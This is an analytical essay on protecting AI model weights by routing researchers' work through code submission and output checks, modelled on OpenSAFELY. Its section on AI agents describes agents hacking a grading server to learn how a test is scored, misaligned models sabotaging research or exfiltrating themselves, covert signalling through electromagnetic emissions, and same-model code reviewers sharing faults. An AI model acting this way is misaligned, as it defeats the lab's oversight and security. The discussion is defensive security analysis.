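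Health data holders must consider criminals and foreign states as well as careless academics. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* describes a warning from the Alan Turing Institute that states are trying to steal sensitive data from British AI researchers. The British government has also classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. According to The Record, the government said this would deter criminals from attacking centres that hold health and financial data, but did not explain how. Some health records, such as those of a minister or a spy, would also be valuable to a foreign state. Ritchie's honest researcher is therefore a good guide to what output checkers will see, but does not represent everyone who might attack the servers.

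### When an AI agent writes the code

AI agents now also write and run experiments, and they fit neither picture of the person submitting code. An agent has no degree to verify or career to lose, and a court cannot imprison it. A course designed to win a researcher's trust has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

Suppose a lab tests several hundred agents on their hacking skills, and some of them break into the computer that holds the grading code to find out how the test is scored. In motive, this would be closer to a workaround breach than to espionage, because the agents would be getting round a barrier to complete their task. Health data holders have long expected researchers to work around barriers, but they have not expected hundreds of users who can find security flaws and exploit them together.

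An agent can also leak information without breaking into a system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may reveal restricted work to an employee who asks it a question.

Thiergart and colleagues recognise misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, since they may sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab. This version of their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they argue that defences against states also address much of this threat. They expect to cover it more directly in later versions.

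That argument is convincing for the technical controls. A cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or a model is trying to send the weights out, and code written by agents runs outside the enclave, away from the weights. Shielded equipment racks would also protect against both, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might learn to send messages through a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The argument is weaker for the controls on people, because much of the draft's defence against insiders consists of interviews, background checks and restrictions on former employees, which a lab cannot apply to a model.

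Code review also becomes harder, because agents can write programs much faster than people can read them. A lab will be tempted to let AI review the code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to mislead an AI reviewer. If the author and the reviewer are copies of the same model, they may also share the same faults, and a second approval would then add much less protection than a second person's approval does at OpenSAFELY.

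## Which research on model weights could be done by submitting code?

Researchers could probably do most of their work on a checkpoint by submitting code and getting small results back. Benchmark runs and fine-tuning experiments suit this arrangement well. Interpretability research suits it less well, because researchers often need to explore a model's internals before they know what to measure. Debugging a large training run is also a poor fit, because engineers can rarely wait for a reviewer.

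For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access to models they needed. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 used models that the researchers' own organisation had built and nine used open models. None relied solely on a company's online interface. Six papers in other areas did, five of them about evaluating models. One interviewee said interpretability researchers would "need everything", including full access to the model's code. Another thought it was possible to map parts of a model's structure without seeing its weights.

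The study shows what access researchers used in the early 2020s, which may be more than they needed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, and AL3 gives full access, including fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues say an interface can offer some of the tools for deeper access without handing over the model's parameters.

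### Benchmark runs

A benchmark run needs the least access, because the program only has to send questions to the model and mark the answers. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the marks for 1,000 questions fit in 125 bytes, and a reviewer can understand them quickly.

Researchers usually want to read some of the answers too, since a low score may mean the model refused to answer or the test was faulty. They could read them inside the secure system. Evaluators may also want log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. Charnock and colleagues say these make measurements more precise, but the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models also used log-probabilities to recover a layer. The program can average them before any results leave the secure system.

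Checks on benchmark results have to be quick. The testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenSAFELY clears most release requests in under seven days, but even half that wait would have used up much of the evaluators' time.

### Fine-tuning experiments

Researchers can already fine-tune large models without holding the weights. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a commercial service in which the researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer while the training runs on the company's chips. The program repeats a few commands. One sends in examples and calculates how to adjust the model to reduce its errors, another makes the adjustment, and a third gets an answer from the partly trained model. The service offers open-weight models with up to more than a trillion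 parameters. It trains only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The main result is the loss at each step, which measures the model's errors. A graph of 500 loss values takes up about 2 kilobytes and is easy to review. But the adapter can contain gigabytes of numbers that no reviewer could interpret. Tinker lets customers download their adapters, but a lab could keep adapters on its own systems and let researchers test them there.

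Researchers who study training methods often want to write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* says this function can run on the researcher's computer, which receives log-probabilities from the server. At one four-byte number per token, training on 10 million tokens would send the researcher 40 megabytes. Tinker can also run some custom loss functions on the server, which a lab with a tight limit on outgoing data would need to do.

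Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* argues that an interface like Tinker could replace much of the direct access that labs give their staff. Redwood guesses that 90% of researchers at leading AI developers who fine-tune models do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights. Most research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and on how training affects a model's personality, could use the interface instead. Other work needs closer access, but mostly to models that are not worth stealing. For example, people who make training run faster can use an early checkpoint, and people who study pre-training mostly experiment on small models. Interpretability is the main kind of research that needs closer access to a model worth stealing.

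Redwood had early access to Tinker in exchange for reporting bugs. Its figures are informed guesses, but its argument doesn't depend on them being exact. If only a tenth of researchers still needed the weights, the lab could watch that tenth much more closely. The interface might slow some experiments, because each training step has to cross the network. It's also unclear whether a lab could notice someone secretly training a model to misbehave.

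A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* predicts that labs will want such interfaces for their own staff, so that they depend less on trusting employees. That would also make it easier to give outsiders access, though the commenter warns that a fine-tuning interface may still leak sensitive methods.

### How researchers study a model hosted elsewhere

The closest working example for interpretability is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service developed at Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation. It runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, and researchers use it through a Python library called nnsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the library.

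In one of their examples, a researcher changes three neurons inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it completes the sentence "The truth is the". After some lines that choose the model, the layer and the neurons, the experiment is short:

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line gives the prompt and specifies that the experiment should run remotely. The second sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token, which makes the model continue with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The third marks the model's output to be sent back to the researcher.

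In the 2024 design, nnsight turns these lines into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to NDIF instead of running the lines on the researcher's computer. The server inserts the operations into the model's calculation, runs it, and returns whatever the researcher marked with "save". Before sending anything, nnsight can check the sizes and types of the numbers, which catches many mistakes without needing the weights.

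How much data is returned depends on how carefully the researcher writes that third line. In the example, it returns the model's entire output, which includes a score for each of about 128,000 possible tokens at every position in the prompt. For a five-token prompt at two bytes a score, that is about 1.3 megabytes. The researcher only wants to know which word scored highest, and a program could work this out on the server and return a few bytes.

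NDIF's users already have a reason to keep results small, because sending large ones is slow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, which sends a model's internal values to the researcher's computer to be edited and sent back. In an experiment that changed those values, NDIF was much faster because it did the editing and measuring on the server.

### What NDIF restricts, and how large it is

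NDIF keeps its users' experiments from interfering with one another. The experiments share a loaded model, but each works on a copy of its parameters and cannot permanently change the original. Users describe their experiments as graphs, which makes sharing the model safer than it would be if they could run arbitrary code. By contrast, Garçon, an internal Anthropic system from 2021, let researchers run arbitrary code to inspect models on a remote cluster, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model.

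The NDIF team's position paper, *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, says that researchers can modify a hosted model "without taking custody" of it. But the service isn't designed to keep the weights secret. The project page *NNsight and NDIF* lists model parameters among the things users can access, and anyone with permission to use an open model can download it anyway. NDIF shows that researchers can do serious interpretability work by sending in code, but not that they could do it under a strict limit on the results they get back, or that the system would stop someone trying to steal the weights.

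Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt their approach for secret models. A company would have to stop users from saving parameters and limit the other values they could save, since enough activations can reveal a layer's weights.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six machines with four older A40 chips each. The largest model it mentions is DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters. The eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model would barely fit even at one byte per parameter. More than 110 published papers have used NDIF or nnsight. Users can request particular checkpoints, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The computing is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says users need an American affiliation or collaborator.

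### Reading activations

To find out where a model stores a fact, a researcher might use activation patching. She runs the model on two similar sentences, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for each of 50 tokens at each of 100 layers gives 5,000 measurements, which fit in 10 kilobytes. A grid of these measurements shows which parts of the model affect the answer. A reviewer who knows the field could understand the grid and compare it with the code.

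The activations themselves are far too large to export, and a reviewer could not read them to tell real activations from stolen weights. Researchers who want to explore them would need to work inside the secure system, but the draft SL5 standard would not let them code interactively there. So they would have to guess in advance which measurements might be interesting, much as an OpenSAFELY user has to plan for errors she cannot see.

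### Training interpretability tools

The simplest interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in a model's activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. Training a probe requires many activations, but Bucknall and Trager point out that researchers may not have to see them. The submitted program can train the probe inside the secure environment and report only the probe's accuracy, which takes a few bytes.

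A probe for a layer of 10,000 values has about 10,000 weights, which take up 20 kilobytes at two bytes each. A researcher could export it under a loose size limit, though a reviewer could not check what the numbers mean. A sparse autoencoder is much bigger. It rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable idea. With a million features for the same layer, it would have about 20 billion weights and take up 40 gigabytes. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per researcher per day, a lab of 1,000 researchers would need 40 days to export it.

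The lab could keep the tool next to the model and release descriptions of what the tool found. To describe a feature, a researcher usually reads passages of text that activate it strongly. Twenty passages of 50 words come to about 6 kilobytes, which a reviewer can read. For thousands of features, it is better to read the passages where the model is kept.

### Editing weights

Some researchers change a model's weights directly, for example to replace one fact it has learned. They then test whether the model uses the new fact and whether the edit has broken anything else. The results are a few scores from before and after the edit, which fit in less than a kilobyte. The edit can be made to a temporary copy of the model that stays inside the secure environment.

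Researchers can make some edits to a model without seeing what they are changing. One example, from Bucknall and Trager, is ablation, in which a researcher sets part of a model to zero or to its average value and observes the effect. More precise edits calculate new weights from the old ones, so the program has to read the old ones. The program's results are easy to understand, but a reviewer has to read the code carefully to make sure that no weights are hidden in them. The reviewer has to check the model's answers just as carefully, because someone who can edit a model might make its answers reveal its weights.

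### Debugging a training run

Suppose the loss jumps after weeks of training. The cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a mistake in the code. An engineer might look at error messages, then at how strongly each layer is changing, then at individual numbers, choosing each step based on the results of the last. Nobody can predict how much data she will need. A reviewer could read the error messages but would struggle to judge a dump of raw numbers.

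Delay is also expensive. If the run uses 10,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, stopping it for a week wastes about $3.4 million. A lab would probably need a few on-call engineers who could work inside the secure system, just as OpenSAFELY has staff who can look at a dataset when something goes wrong. Engineers could reproduce some faults on an early checkpoint, as Redwood Research suggests for performance work, but they would still need the current checkpoint for faults that appear only late in training.

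The table gives typical results for each kind of work, using the sizes above.

| Work | Access the program needs | What must come back | Size | Can a reviewer understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Send prompts | Marks | 125 bytes for 1,000 questions | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Train an adapter | Loss graph, test scores | About 2 kB | Yes, if the adapter stays inside |
| Reading activations | Read internal values | Grid of measurements | 10 kB | Yes, with specialist knowledge |
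| Training interpretability tools | Read many internal values | Accuracy, descriptions of features | Bytes to a few kB | Yes, if the tool stays inside |
| Editing weights | Change a temporary copy | Scores before and after | Under 1 kB | The scores are easy, the code is harder |
| Debugging a training run | Potentially everything | Logs, graphs, raw numbers | Unpredictable | Often not, and rarely in time |

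### What would replace dummy data?

A researcher who cannot open the real checkpoint could test her code on a model with the same architecture and random weights, the nearest equivalent to OpenSAFELY's randomly generated patients. She would find errors such as a misspelled layer name or a matrix of the wrong size. But the model would produce gibberish, so she could not tell whether, for example, her test for honesty worked. If the model were tiny, she would also miss faults that appear only when a model is spread over many chips.

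A small trained model of the same design is more useful, because it can answer questions and make mistakes. NDIF recommends that researchers develop a method on a small model and then run the same code on a large one. AI researchers are better off here than health researchers, whose random dummy data contain no real patterns.

However, some abilities appear only in larger models. Bucknall and Trager cite a list of more than 100, including three-digit arithmetic. A small model that cannot plan won't help a researcher test code for studying how a model plans a long deception. Many researchers study weak models anyway. In a set of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on a general knowledge test where guessing earns 25%. Findings from these weaker models may or may not hold for a lab's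 best model.

Large open-weight models have more of these abilities. Their design differs from the lab's own, so code that names particular layers may need changes before it runs on the real checkpoint. They were also trained differently, so they won't show behaviour that comes from the lab's methods, such as an unusual way of refusing requests. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees complained that open models struggled to keep track of what "x" and "y" stood for, while GPT-4 managed easily. Open models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the same problem arises whenever an ability first appears in a model whose weights are secret.

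| Stand-in | Errors it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Wrong names, sizes and types | All learned behaviour |
| Small model of the same design | Many mistakes in the method | Abilities and hardware faults that appear only at full size |
| Large open-weight model | Mistakes in studying advanced abilities | Differences in the lab's design and training |

A researcher could use all three in turn. An early checkpoint of the real model would fill some of the remaining gaps, because it has the same design and size as the final model, though few of its abilities.

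Stand-ins can also give away secrets. A model with random weights reveals how many layers the real one has and how large they are. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought any interface for interpretability would have to disclose much of this. Redwood estimates that changes to architecture account for less than half of the progress in training methods since the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. A lab might therefore let its own staff see the architecture, but be less willing to show it to outsiders.

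### When the code is a secret too

OpenSAFELY can publish its researchers' programs because the valuable secrets are in the patient records. In an AI lab, the program may be worth stealing too. A better loss function might be ten lines of code, and a competitor who read them could use the idea without seeing the weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND call such ideas algorithmic insights: new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its insights are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The researchers identify 44 ways to steal insights and define five security levels for protecting them, alongside the five for weights. The first two levels require little more than good ordinary security practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme against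 insider threats. The top two may require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel.

A lab can choose a different level of protection for each kind of secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of protecting weights at the fourth level and insights at the second. But someone who obtains the weights may be able to work out some of the insights behind them.

If everyone had to submit code, the system's archive would become a new target for theft, because it would hold almost every method the lab had tried, including the failures. If 1,000 researchers each submitted 100 programs a year, each 10 kilobytes long, the archive would grow by only a gigabyte a year. A limit on outgoing data that protected a terabyte of weights would therefore do little to protect the archive.

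Reviewers would also be a target, since they would read everyone's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know the whole, as the central principle for protecting insights. A lab could give each team its own reviewers, who would then know only that team's methods. But they would be less likely to notice if programs from two teams looked harmless separately but together leaked part of a model.

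Tinker customers can keep the code of a custom loss function hidden from Thinking Machines by running it on their own computers. An outside evaluator might want the same protection for a secret test. But for a lab checking its own staff, the same setup would hide the code that a reviewer needs to read.

Secrecy also deprives the lab of the outside scrutiny that OpenSAFELY gets from its public code and logs. A lab could publish the code for a safety test without publishing its training methods. It could also let an outside auditor read the archive under a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor would then know enough to become a target for recruitment.
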